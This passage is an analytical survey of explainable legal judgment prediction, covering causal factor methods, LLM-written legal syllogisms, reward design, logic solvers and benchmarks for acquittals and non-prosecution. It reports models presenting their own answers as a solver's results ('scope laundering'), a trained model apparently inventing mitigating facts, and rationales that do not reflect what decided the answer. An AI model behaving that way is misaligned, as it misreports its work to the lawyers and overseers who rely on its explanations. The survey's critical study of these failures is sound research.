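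Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Everything Has a Cause*, tried to separate facts that lead to a charge from facts that merely accompany it. Their program extracts the most distinctive words for each charge and groups similar ones into factors such as "lie" or "forge". For each case, it records only whether a factor is present. An algorithm then proposes a graph of causes and effects among the factors and charges, and the program estimates the strength of each link from a factor T to a charge Y:

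strength = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

A factor's strength is how much more likely the charge would become if the factor were added to a case and nothing else changed. Past cases can't be changed, so the program compares cases that have the factor with otherwise similar cases that lack it. To choose between confusable charges, the program adds up the strengths of the factors present and passes the totals to a classifier. Liu, Yin and colleagues report that this works best relative to other methods when there are few training cases.

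The word "cause" is stronger than the data can support. The program excludes any arrow from a charge to a fact because courts decide charges from facts. But the facts in CAIL2018 reflect the judge's emphasis, so the charge quite plausibly influences their wording. The program could therefore wrongly label a judge's habitual phrase as a cause of the conviction.

*From Graph to Word Bag* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses more legal knowledge to build its word lists. Legal experts drew a graph of the elements that distinguish similar charges. For each charge, the program collects words that are common in its cases and keeps those close enough in meaning to the elements in the graph. The network has a separate set of attention weights for each charge, and training penalises it when its attention is not on the listed words.

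Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on theft, fraud, robbery and forcible seizure, with 1,000 cases of each. The network reached 92.5% accuracy with the lists and 88.8% without them. When they made the lists from frequent words without comparing them with the elements, accuracy was 89.5%, so the comparison seems to account for most of the gain. Their counts of individual errors are less reliable, since those for the final version add up to 4,237 cases in a test of 4,000.

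In one of their examples, a man saw a phone at another man's feet in a public toilet, took advantage of his "unpreparedness" and "snatched away" the phone. Without such lists, a network with ordinary attention put weight on the date and the time, 02:02, and predicted theft. The hour proves no element of theft, though thefts may well be more common then. With the lists and separate weights, the network attended to "unpreparedness" and "snatched away" and correctly predicted forcible seizure. The judge's wording may have helped, because "snatched away" comes close to naming the offence.

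A word list also inherits any gap in the graph it is built from. Li, Chen and colleagues separate robbery from forcible seizure by whether the violence is against a person or property. A list built on that distinction would favour words such as "beat" over "baton", and would probably move the prediction in the handbag case towards forcible seizure.

### Selection with language models

Since late 2025, researchers have combined these methods with language models. Pawar and colleagues predict which articles of a law apply to a case, using Indian criminal judgments and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One of their programs uses each article's text to compute separate attention weights for the sentences in a case, then cites up to three sentences with the highest weights. For a charge of theft in a building, it cited the sentence in which the owner finds his storeroom open and his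 machinery gone. The program did much better on ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights (average F1 of 0.76) than on 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code (0.36), many of which closely resemble one another.

Their other program prompts a language model with the text of an article and a summary of the case to decide whether the article applies and explain why. Because the law is in the prompt, developers can update an amended article without retraining the model. But under the prompt's instructions, an article applies if "at least one event or condition" in the case corresponds to one in the article, whereas criminal law requires the case to match all of them.

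A forgery case that Pawar and colleagues discuss shows the difference. A man accused a bank's president and secretary of inserting a false clause in the bank's minutes book. Section 465 of the Indian Penal Code punishes forgery in general, while Section 467 punishes forging particular documents, such as wills and valuable securities. Pawar and colleagues explain that Section 467 does not apply because a minutes book is not one of the documents it lists. Under a literal reading of their prompt, it would apply because the case and the section both involve forgery.

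The rule may partly explain GPT-4o mini's errors on European cases. The model found 89% of the articles that applicants had relied on, but fewer than half of the articles it named were correct. On Indian cases, it missed most of the applicable sections, partly because it considered only five candidates the attention program had preselected. GPT-4o mini is small and fairly old. A newer model would probably do better, but it would still need a prompt requiring every element.

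Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, return to causal graphs and use a language model to refine them. The model receives candidate words and entries from a legal dictionary. It identifies each word's legal meaning, checks whether the word relates to an element of the offences in question, removes names, places and dates, and reviews the result. It also suggests the direction of links that the statistics leave uncertain. The strengths of the links then guide the attention of a smaller network, which predicts the charge.

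On five groups of confusable charges from CAIL2018, this program averaged 89.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 88.5% reached by ordinary BERT, a language model from 2018. Accuracy fell to 87.3% without the language model's filtering of words, and to 86.2% without the guidance on attention. The program did worst, at 84.9%, on the group that includes the handbag case, which consists of robbery, forcible seizure and kidnapping.

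The language model in this program assesses words without the context of the case at hand. It can classify "baton" as relevant to robbery, but it does so once for all cases, so the man in the handbag case and the nightwatchman have the same factor.

### Unchecked elements and the wrong person

Information needed to check an element can also be removed before the program receives the facts. Chao and colleagues replaced every number in the facts with a placeholder to reduce distraction. Pawar and colleagues had a better reason to mask all digits, because many of their case descriptions mention the sections that the program is supposed to predict. They accept that this also hides sums of money and say that such figures seldom matter. In Chinese law they often do, because taking a "relatively large amount" is part of the definition of ordinary theft. A program that isn't given the amount cannot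 check that condition, even if the passages it highlights are sensible.

In other cases, the relevant fact is present but the program doesn't use it. In one of Chao and colleagues' cases, two men fought over a phone, and one of them said that he had heart disease. The other kept fighting, and the first man collapsed and died. The program correctly predicted negligent homicide, which Chao and colleagues attribute to the attention it gave to the fight, the heart attack and the death. None of these shows what the survivor foresaw. The most direct evidence of that is the warning about heart disease, which they do not list among the words that mattered.

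A program may also attach a fact to the wrong person. Section 34 of the Indian Penal Code makes people jointly liable for a crime they commit with a common intention. In Pawar and colleagues' study, a language model's explanation of why Section 34 applied to an assault on a man called Madhukar wrongly named four of his relatives as the people who had acted together to harm him. The relatives had not taken part in the attack. The model correctly predicted that Section 34 applied, so a test of accuracy would have counted this as a success.

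Methods that record only whether a word is present are especially prone to this error. If the police had found the baton on a passer-by who helped stop the man with the handbag, the correct charge would be forcible seizure. But the facts would still mention a snatched bag and a baton, so Liu, Yin and colleagues' program would record the same factors.

Cases with several defendants make the problem worse, and most training data leave them out. CAIL2018 has none, and both Chao and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues removed them from their own collections. *JPO* (2026), which presents a way of training language models to write structured legal reasoning, includes a test of models trained only on single-defendant cases. Their performance dropped more sharply on 800 cases with several defendants than on 1,000 cases with several charges. The new training method still beat ordinary fine-tuning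 on every measure. Its developers think a fuller solution would need a separate chain of reasoning for each defendant, which they have not yet built.

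## Having a language model write the legal reasoning

A program that copies passages from the facts can point to the baton in the handbag case, but it cannot explain why the baton counts as a weapon, because that reason comes from the law. A written rationale, which a language model composes in its own sentences, can include that reason, but it can also include one that is wrong in law or that did not affect the model's choice of charge.

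### From the court view to the syllogism

In the "court view" section of a Chinese judgment, the judges explain how the facts lead to the charge and the sentence. Researchers were training programs to write this section before large language models became common. One program from 2021 generated the reasons and the judgment together. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) objected in *Towards Interactivity and Interpretability* that a judge who found a mistake in the program's reasons could not correct it and get a new prediction.

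Their own program, RLJP, first turns the facts into one short rationale for the charge and another for the penalty. Separate networks then predict the judgment. In their example, the victim refused to lend a man money, and he pushed the victim to the ground, tied the victim up with a cloth belt and took 1,100 yuan. The charge rationale is a single sentence: he forcibly robbed the victim by violence, for the purpose of illegal possession. A judge who disagrees can edit that sentence before the networks predict the judgment. However, RLJP predicts the article of the code from the facts alone, so the edit can change the charge but not the article, and a judge could end up with a charge of forcible seizure under the article on robbery.

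Nobody had written rationales for the 89,768 cases in the dataset, so Wu and colleagues extracted them from the court views by matching stock phrases. For the charge rationale, they took the text between "The Court held that the defendant" and "The behavior has constituted". A program trained on such text learns to summarise as courts do. In the example, the sentence gives the result of subsumption, "violence", without explaining why tying someone up is violence.

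Large language models made it possible to ask for that step in a prompt. Yang, Deng and Dou (2025), in *GLARE*, credit Jiang and Yang with introducing legal syllogism reasoning for this task in 2023. A legal syllogism has a rule as its major premise, the facts as its minor premise, and a conclusion that follows from the two. For the handbag case it could run like this:

- Major premise: anyone who commits forcible seizure while carrying an implement in order to commit a crime is guilty of robbery.
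- Minor premise: the man committed forcible seizure while carrying a baton in order to commit a crime.
- Conclusion: the man is guilty of robbery.

The difficult part is the minor premise, which is true only because of the man's remark to the officers. A syllogism shows a lawyer which premises to check, but its form doesn't make them true. If the major premise were "anyone who pulls a bag from someone's shoulder uses violence", the same form would lead just as easily to the conclusion that the man committed robbery.

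### Looking up the law while reasoning

Yang and colleagues noticed that reasoning models tended to settle on the likeliest charge without comparing it with similar ones. They blamed a lack of legal knowledge more than a lack of reasoning ability. Their system, GLARE, supplies knowledge at three points:

1. The model reads the facts and names some candidate charges. GLARE adds similar charges from the same chapter of the criminal code, similar charges from other chapters, and charges that often occur together with the candidates in past cases.
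2. GLARE retrieves five similar past cases. Each comes with a written explanation of why its charge was right and why the alternatives were wrong.
3. The model works through the candidates with syllogisms. When it needs a definition or a threshold, or cannot separate two charges, it writes a query, searches the web and continues with the results.

The first step would help with the handbag case, where LawThinker might never search for the rule on weapons. GLARE would probably add robbery to the list as soon as the model proposed forcible seizure. The model would then have to explain why one charge applied and the other did not.

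Yang and colleagues tested GLARE on 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, sampled evenly across charges so that common offences did not dominate. They also tested it on difficult charges, which either had fewer than 100 cases or were easy to confuse with each other, such as robbery and forcible seizure. The table gives the accuracy of QwQ-32B with different kinds of help.

| What the model received | All charges | Difficult charges |
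|---|---|---|
| The facts only | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| The facts and five past cases with their outcomes | 89.4% | 84.6% |
| The full GLARE system | 89.7% | 90.7% |

Across the full range of charges, past cases without any reasoning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On the difficult charges, however, GLARE's additional knowledge improved results by another 6.1 points.

It is harder to tell how much the written explanations contribute. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 80.0% when Yang and colleagues removed the module that supplies past cases with explanations, but by only 0.1 points when they removed either of the other two modules. They read this as evidence that the explanations are valuable. But removing the module presumably removed the past cases too, and the table shows how much those help by themselves.

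A language model wrote these explanations in advance, and its prompt included the correct charge. Its task was to "analyze the reasons for selecting the correct charge while excluding the others". In one example, a man called Song bought two forged invoices to document rent payments, and the correct charge was issuing false invoices. Song also possessed the forged invoices, so the explanation has to rule out the charge of possession. It does so on the grounds that the more serious offence prevails and that possession carries at most two years in prison, against seven for issuing. But Article 210-1 of the criminal code also allows up to seven years for possession when the quantity is huge. The charge matches the label and the paragraph reads like competent legal analysis, but one of its main reasons is wrong. GLARE would then show this explanation to the model as an example of good reasoning.

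### Training a four-step trace

GLARE leaves the language model unchanged. *JPO*, from August 2026, describes a way to train small models (three to eight billion parameters) to write their reasoning in four steps: extract the facts, analyse the articles, determine the charge and predict the sentence.

The training has two stages. In the first, a larger "teacher" model writes a four-step trace for each of 239,515 cases, and the small model learns to produce similar traces. The second stage is reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases. The model writes several answers to each case, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The formula is:

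reward = 0.75 · legal + 0.0625 · structure + 0.1875 · consistency

The legal part compares the model's articles, charge and sentence with those in the judgment, and also checks the format of the answer. If A is the set of articles in the judgment and Â is the set that the model predicted, the article reward is:

R_article = (|Â ∩ A| / |Â|) · (|Â ∩ A| / |A|)

The first fraction is the share of predicted articles that are correct, and the second is the share of required articles that the model found. Suppose the judgment in the handbag case listed only Article 263, on robbery, and the model predicted Articles 263 and 267. One of its two articles is correct, and it found the only article required, so the reward is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. The model would lose half of the reward for citing Article 267, which contains the rule on weapons, because the formula measures agreement with the judgment's list,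 not legal relevance.

The charge reward has the same form, with the predicted charges Ĉ and the correct charges C:

R_charge = (|Ĉ ∩ C| / |Ĉ|) · (|Ĉ ∩ C| / |C|)

A model that hedged by predicting both robbery and forcible seizure would also get 0.5.

Neither of these terms measures whether the reasoning is correct. The structure reward only checks that each of the four steps is present and long enough, so a full-length analysis of the wrong element would earn the same structure reward as a correct one.

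The consistency reward is the average of three scores. The first is a simple statistical model's estimate of how probable each predicted article is, given the words in the case facts. The second comes from a table that rates each pair of article and charge 2 if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if the connection is indirect and 0 if there is none. The third compares the predicted sentence with past sentences for the same charge. All three use only the case facts and the model's final predictions. Two traces with the same predictions and adequate length would therefore earn the same reward, even if one explained why the baton was a weapon and the other never mentioned the baton.

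JPO also adjusts how strongly training changes each step of the trace, so every word in the statutory analysis shares one consistency score. In a finer version, another model judged how well the text supported each word. This raised average F1 for charges only from 0.921 to 0.925 and required about two and a half times the computing resources for training, so JPO uses the simpler design.

They acknowledge that these rewards do not fully capture why particular facts satisfy an element or why a neighbouring charge should be excluded. They also report that the consistency scores correlate with legal experts' ratings of the corresponding steps (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.71), so traces with higher scores tend to be better. The scores are therefore useful for training on thousands of cases, but they are weak evidence about the quality of any particular trace.

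The method predicts charges well. With a seven-billion-parameter model, its average F1 for charges on CAIL2018 was 0.842 after the first stage and 0.897 after the second.

### Reasons written after the answer

The teacher in JPO's first stage receives the facts and the judgment, with a prompt to explain how the facts lead to that judgment. The training text is therefore a justification of an answer the teacher was given, much like the explanations in GLARE's past cases.

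This matters most where the facts leave an element in doubt. A judge deciding whether someone intended an injury might find the evidence insufficient. The teacher is given the conviction and asked to find facts that support intent, so nothing in its task calls for discussing facts that point the other way. The small model is not given the judgment for a new case, but it was trained on several hundred thousand traces in which every element was found to be satisfied.

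One of JPO's printed examples shows a likely result. Two neighbours argued about drainage pipes, and one pushed the other, who fell and broke his leg. The trace correctly predicts intentional injury under Article 234 and gets full marks for both article and charge. It treats the element of intent as met because the man pushed his neighbour intentionally. But a man can push someone on purpose without meaning to injure him, and the trace doesn't discuss intent to injure, the only element that was really open to dispute. Chinese law punishes negligent injury only when the injury is serious, and the experts in this case classed it as minor, so without intent to injure there might have been no crime.

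The same trace then lowers the sentence because the man "voluntarily surrendered", although the printed facts mention no surrender. Another printed trace refers to compensation of 22,000 yuan, a figure also missing from the facts. Perhaps the paper shortened the facts for publication. If not, the model invented a mitigating circumstance and reduced the sentence because of it.

JPO's developers tested for this problem. In early experiments, an unconstrained prompt produced explanations that began from the answer and worked backwards. They replaced it with the four-step prompt, which still gives the teacher model the judgment but makes it start with the facts. Legal collaborators then edited 500 test cases, changing one decisive fact in each, such as the quantity of drugs or the grade of an injury. The fully trained model changed its article, charge or sentence as the law required in 83% of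 cases, compared with 61% after only the first stage of training. When the developers repeated the full training with the older prompt, the model did so in only 60%.

The test measures whether the final answer responds to the facts. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the traces drive the prediction "rather than decorate it", because a model could respond to the facts correctly whatever it wrote in the trace. To find out whether the trace matters, someone would have to change it and leave the facts alone. The test is still good evidence that the order of the steps in the teacher's prompt affects how carefully the small model uses the facts.

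### The case for and against written reasons

Written reasons have advantages over highlighted passages. Complete sentences can connect a fact to a rule, explain why a similar charge does not apply, and mention an element that the facts leave open. A defence lawyer can also challenge a sentence with evidence, which she can't do with an attention weight. For example, she can answer "he carried the baton in order to commit a crime" with evidence that he had just come from work, whether or not the sentence reflects how the model reached its answer.

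The main objection is that a language model can write fluent reasons for almost any outcome. Here are two invented rationales for the handbag case:

- The man told officers that he brought the baton in case anyone tried to stop him. He therefore carried it in order to commit a crime, and Article 267 requires the court to treat the seizure as robbery.
- The man never drew the baton and the woman never saw it. It played no part in the taking, which was complete once the strap slipped off, so the offence is forcible seizure.

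Both paragraphs are clear and cite true facts. The second is wrong because Article 267 does not require the man to use or show the weapon, but only a reader who knows that would notice the error. With a prompt like GLARE's, which supplies the charge and asks for reasons, a developer could get either paragraph by changing one word. Research on language models in general has also found that their written reasoning does not always match what determined the answer.

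A written rationale is therefore most useful to someone who can check it. Because checking takes time, some researchers have looked for ways to automate it.

### Translating the reasoning into logic

A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. For a legal question, a language model first translates the law and the facts into formal statements. The solver then adds the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows from the translated law and facts.

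The rule on armed seizure could look like this, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

seizure ∧ carries(baton) ∧ (prohibited(baton) ∨ for_crime(baton)) → robbery

Suppose the translation includes the seizure and the baton but omits the man's remark. The solver cannot derive robbery, because nothing establishes that the baton was a prohibited implement or that he carried it for the crime. A language model might add one of these premises without support, whereas the solver's failure to derive robbery shows the lawyer that a premise is missing.

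*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works with real legal text, using clauses from confidentiality agreements rather than criminal cases. Five models had to decide whether a given statement followed from a clause, contradicted it or did neither. They were tested in several ways. In one, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the text into logic and then gave its own answer from the translation. In a third, the Z3 solver worked out the answer from the same translation.

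| Model | Direct answer | Model's answer from the logic | Solver's answer from the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models were more accurate when they answered from the logic themselves than when the solver ran it, and for three of them this was the most accurate method. But the higher accuracy did not come from faithful reasoning. The prompt told the models to run the solver to get their answer, but they often skipped this step and presented an answer as the solver's result when running the solver gave a different one. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A reader would have seen formal logic followed by a conclusion and could not have told that the conclusion came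 from somewhere else. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen if unusable inputs are left out.

Many of the errors behind the solver's low scores came from code that was still unusable after three attempts at repair. For DeepSeek-V3.2, such code accounts for 23.6 of the 54.7 percentage points of error. Models also added premises that the contract did not contain. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request included permissions and continuing obligations that were not in the text. A solver treats such premises like any others, so its answer can be logically valid and still have no basis in the document.

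In other cases the solver did not draw a conclusion because legal texts leave a lot unsaid. One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose. People also find it hard to judge what strictly follows, and two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples. Criminal cases also rely on unstated assumptions. Nothing in the handbag case establishes that the man was sane. A court would presume it, but a solver can use the presumption only if someone writes it down.

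Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer and show them to a lawyer. In the handbag case without the man's remark, it could return a short question about whether the baton was a prohibited implement or the man carried it for the crime. Answering that question would be a much better use of a lawyer's time than rereading a page of fluent prose.

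### Solvers for criminal statutes

Several recent systems apply solvers to criminal law. An example from Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, shows how a case passes through one of them. A man with earlier drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. Two language models read the facts, one with instructions to argue for conviction and the other for acquittal. The first emphasised his record and cited the article on repeat offenders. The second emphasised his confession and cited the article that allows leniency. Another model turned their findings into formal statements, and Z3 tested the rules on drug trafficking from the most severe to the least:

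1. A large quantity or the gravest circumstances: not satisfied.
2. A medium quantity, such as 10 to 50 grams of methamphetamine: not satisfied.
3. A small quantity with serious circumstances: not satisfied.
4. A small quantity without such circumstances: satisfied, so the maximum is three years in prison.

The system's answer was two years, while the court had imposed one year and two months. Both are within the limit, and these rules set only that limit. The third step also depends on an earlier judgement that the circumstances were not serious, which was given to Z3 as a fact.

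The same group's newer system, LexGuard, has a fuller description. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, use language models to translate Chinese statutes and judicial interpretations into formal conditions, then check the translations for contradictions and try them on known cases. An article must first cover the type of offender, the protected interest and the conduct. Each clause within it then has its own test:

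clause test = elements ∧ thresholds ∧ no exception

The elements here are the mental state, the harmful result and the causal link between conduct and result. Every condition must hold, so strong evidence of conduct cannot compensate for a missing mental state, as it can in CECP. The scheme also includes exceptions, such as self-defence, and thresholds, such as amounts of money. Each fact is paired with its supporting passage, so a lawyer can trace a condition back to the case. The scheme is less suited to the handbag case, because it allows only four mental states: intentional, negligent, knowing and unknown. None of these covers why a man carried a baton, so someone would have to add his purpose as a separate circumstance.

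LexGuard uses GPT-5.2 as its language model. Chen and colleagues compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2 alone on groups of similar articles, counting an answer as right only if it contained every applicable article in the group and no others. In cases where at least one article in the group applied, LexGuard was right 88.71% of the time and GPT-5.2 alone 58.57%. Most of GPT-5.2's errors were omissions. In a separate test on offence-specific articles, removing the solver reduced LexGuard's F1 from 79.0 to 61.0, below GPT-5.2 alone at 69.9. The solver therefore greatly improves the choice of articles, but none of these figures measures whether the facts in the explanation are right.

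Passing the solver's checks is also much easier than being correct. On one dataset, 94.2% of the sentences GPT-5.2 proposed by itself passed these checks, and LexGuard's rate was hardly higher, at 94.6%. Yet GPT-5.2's F1 for offence-specific articles was only 75.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in identifying people or conditions carries through the whole process, and that their rules cannot fully represent provisions the legislature deliberately left vague.

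*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a similar system for sentencing and drafting documents under South Korea's 2026 guidelines. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a system whose developers encoded some articles of the Italian criminal code by hand, which avoids translation errors by a language model. One of their rules, which closely matches the problem in the handbag case, classifies a taking as snatch theft if there is a theft, force against the thing, and "not" violence against the person. In this kind of logic programming, "not" means that the program cannot establish the violence from the facts it has. If whoever enters the facts overlooks a blow to the victim, the program will return snatch theft, even though every step of its derivation is valid.

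## Cases in which no crime is made out

Sometimes no charge fits the facts, or the evidence does not prove them, and prosecutors have to drop the case or the court has to acquit. Many programs that explain charges by their elements miss such cases, even though a single missing element is enough to rule out a charge. They mark every element as satisfied and produce an orderly explanation for a conviction that should not happen.

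### Why every element looks satisfied

Courts convicted every defendant in CAIL2018, so a program never loses marks in training for assuming that all the elements are met.

Prosecutors create much of this imbalance before trial. In China, they review each case and drop those with too little evidence, those that involve no crime, and some that are too minor to punish. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acquittal rate in public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1% since 2010. A program that always answered "guilty", whatever the facts, would therefore be more than 99.9% accurate on these trials.

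The slanted wording of judgments adds to the problem. When a court convicts, its statement of facts largely adopts the prosecution's account, so a program trained only on such statements may learn to treat any allegation as a fact. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (September 2026) calls this tendency "guilty bias".

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case of this bias in DISC-LawLLM, a language model fine-tuned on Chinese legal tasks, including 27,000 examples of judgment prediction. It gave the right answer in 61.07% of guilty cases and in none of the innocent ones. Lu and colleagues cite research on a similar bias in legal memoranda written by language models.

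### Invented innocent cases

Real acquittals are rare in China, so Zhang and colleagues created artificial ones. For their dataset, LJPIV ("legal judgment prediction with innocent verdicts"), they took cases from three Chinese collections and used a language model to rewrite half of them so that the defendant is innocent. The model picked out the sentences that bear on guilt and, given the relevant law, changed them so that the case fails at one stage of the three-stage theory. Three-fifths of the innocent cases fail on the offence elements, a fifth on unlawfulness and a fifth on culpability. Five legal annotators inspected random samples over five rounds and corrected mistakes, such as a fracture that the model had treated as a minor injury.

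Zhang and colleagues then asked models three questions about each case:

1. Which charge, if any, do the facts support?
2. Did the defendant act in self-defence or out of necessity?
3. Was the defendant under age, deaf, mute or blind, or unable through mental illness to recognise or control the act?

The charge stands only if the answers to the second and third questions are both "no". Using these questions without any training raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the CAIL2018 part of the dataset from 29.8% to 50.7%. Fine-tuning on 1,120 LJPIV cases with the three stages raised it to 87.0%, compared with 82.7% without them.

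However, the third question contains a legal error. Under Article 19 of the Chinese Criminal Law, a court may reduce or waive the punishment of a person who is blind or both deaf and mute, but that person has still committed a crime. A program that follows the question literally would find a blind thief innocent, and its explanation would misstate the effect of a real rule.

The gains also shrank on cases from other collections. On the part built from the LeCaRD collection, the model fine-tuned without the three stages had an accuracy of 52.5% but an average F1 of 8.2 across charges. The defendant is innocent in half of these cases, so a model can reach 50% accuracy by answering "innocent" every time, and this model probably came close to doing that. The three-stage version improved accuracy to 56.3% and F1 to 20.2, but the untrained model's F1 was higher, at 21.6.

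Synthetic cases of innocence can also be easy to recognise. OBJECTION's developers criticise one in which a husband chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building. He continues until she stops reacting, then leaves and locks the door so that no one can come in and hurt her. Training on such stories may teach a program to detect strange excuses, which real case files seldom contain.

### Adding a defence lawyer

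OBJECTION needs no training. It uses one language model in two roles, judge and defence lawyer, and works through the three stages in order. At each stage, the judge gives a first opinion. The lawyer must then either raise a reasonable doubt, quoting facts in support, or answer "No Objection". The judge then decides again, under instructions to accept only defence points consistent with the facts. If the case fails at any stage, the program acquits and skips the rest. For the offence stage, both roles also receive a schema, which is the case details sorted by element.

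The developers first tested the parts separately, using the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on 560 LJPIV cases, half of them innocent. The false guilty rate is the share of innocent cases that a system labels guilty.

| Prompt | False guilty rate | Guilty cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.64% | 70.36% |
| Element schema | 56.07% | 21.79% |
| Three stages | 17.86% | 78.21% |
| Schema and three stages | 53.21% | 3.93% |
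| Schema, three stages and lawyer | 10.71% | 33.93% |

The schema nearly doubled the false guilty rate, and OBJECTION concludes that sorting facts by element can reinforce the bias. But the direct question was a poor baseline, because the model's answers to it did not separate innocent cases from guilty ones. It labelled 29.64% of each group guilty. With the schema, it labelled 78.21% of guilty cases guilty and 56.07% of innocent ones. The schema made the model convict far more often, but it also made the verdicts somewhat more informative.

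In the last two rows, the lawyer prevents guilty verdicts for 119 innocent defendants but leads to the acquittal of 84 more guilty ones. The developers accept this trade-off because a false acquittal can be corrected, while a false conviction is irreversible.

Their other results suggest that the lawyer's effect is smaller than it appears in the table. When they removed only the lawyer from the finished system, the false guilty rate on the same cases was 27.86%, compared with 53.21% in the table, and the system missed 37.14% of guilty cases. On that comparison, the lawyer lowers the false guilty rate by 17 points instead of 43 and doesn't make the system miss more guilty cases. Some other difference between the simple combined prompt and the finished system must account for the rest.

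The lawyer's instructions matter a great deal, though. An ordinary critic, which checks whether the reasoning is sound, left the false guilty rate at 55.71%. When the developers added the lawyer to a model already fine-tuned on LJPIV, the combination acquitted nearly everyone, including defendants in 98.93% of guilty cases.

A South Korean case shows what the lawyer contributes. A 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him and cut him. Someone took the knife away. The defendant pinned the man down with a knee on his neck, called the police twice and kept up the pressure for about ten minutes until they arrived, and the man died. The model's first opinion was that the danger had ended when the man lost the knife, so the defence was excessive. In the lawyer's role, it replied that the man was still struggling and making threats,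 and that the defendant held him only until the police came. The final opinion accepted self-defence. The two opinions weigh facts from the same account differently, and a court would also have to decide how to weigh them.

### Real acquittals from South Korea

Synthetic cases cannot show how a program handles real acquittals, so OBJECTION's developers collected 3,412 first-instance judgments from South Korea. Courts convicted in 1,291 cases and acquitted in the rest: 1,464 because the offence was not established, 431 because the act was justified and 226 for lack of culpability. The table compares the full system with the combined prompt without a lawyer.

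| Model | False guilty rate without lawyer | With OBJECTION | Guilty cases missed without lawyer | With OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% | 16.69% | 9.99% | 31.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19% | 29.89% | 1.16% | 36.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73% | 46.39% | 45.08% | 19.05% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 76.75% | 61.95% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.71% | 58.46% | not reported | not reported |

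The headline result, for Qwen, is impressive, but it does not hold across models. With Llama, the system with a defence lawyer convicted more innocent people than the one without, though the developers point out that Llama had been acquitting too readily. GPT-4.1-mini's results barely changed, and it still labelled more than half of the acquitted defendants guilty. All five models are old, and three are very small, so the figures are weak evidence of how adding a defence lawyer would affect a current model.

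The model fine-tuned on LJPIV did worst in one respect, labelling 82.93% of the acquitted defendants guilty but only 49.88% of the convicted ones. A guilty answer from it was therefore weak evidence of innocence. OBJECTION attributes this to overfitting to synthetic cues. The change of country and legal system may also have contributed, since the model had trained only on Chinese cases.

The results are much weaker for identifying the right reason to acquit. The F1 score for getting the three stages right was 0.82 for Qwen on the synthetic Chinese cases and 0.47 on the South Korean ones. OBJECTION raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.08 to 0.34 but left its false guilty rate almost unchanged. Some of the low scores may come from the labels. The developers sorted acquittals partly by keyword and put "no intent" under culpability, but their prompts tell the model to consider intent at the offence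 stage. A model that correctly acquitted for lack of intent could therefore be marked wrong for placing it at the offence stage.

Other errors are clearly the model's. Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 guilty defendants, 370 of them at the offence stage. In roughly 68% of those 370 cases, the elements were satisfied according to its written reasoning but not according to its label, so a lawyer who read the reasoning would have expected a conviction.

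Active police investigators rated the defence arguments in 50 of the South Korean cases on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced them. OBJECTION's arguments averaged 4.42, compared with 2.87 for a rival system in which several copies of a model debate the case. The investigators gave OBJECTION 4.86 for staying close to the facts and 4.12 for resembling a professional legal opinion. These are high ratings from people with little professional reason to favour the defence, but they apply to the arguments and not the verdicts. Investigators could rate a defence argument just as highly when the defendant is guilty. The paper does not report the number of raters or how far they agreed.

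### Decisions not to prosecute

Since Chinese prosecutors filter out most weak cases, their files are a better place than court judgments to look for cases without a crime. Lu and colleagues used published decisions to build PDP-Bench, a test of 4,630 cases covering 190 charges, which they released in May 2026. The models receive information about the suspect, the procedural history, and the facts with a list of evidence. They must choose one of four outcomes:

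- Prosecution.
- Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence, when doubts remain after further investigation.
- Statutory non-prosecution, which Lu and colleagues equate with "not guilty". It covers conduct that is not a crime and also legal bars such as an expired time limit or the suspect's death.
- Discretionary non-prosecution, when the suspect committed a crime but the circumstances are minor and punishment is unnecessary.

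The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the three kinds of non-prosecution. The first column shows how well the same models predict charges on CAIL2018.

| Model | Charge prediction | Insufficient evidence | Not guilty | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.7 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 82.4 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.0 | 66.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 35.1 | 42.4 |
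| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.6 | 55.8 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 62.5 | 30.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 11.5 |

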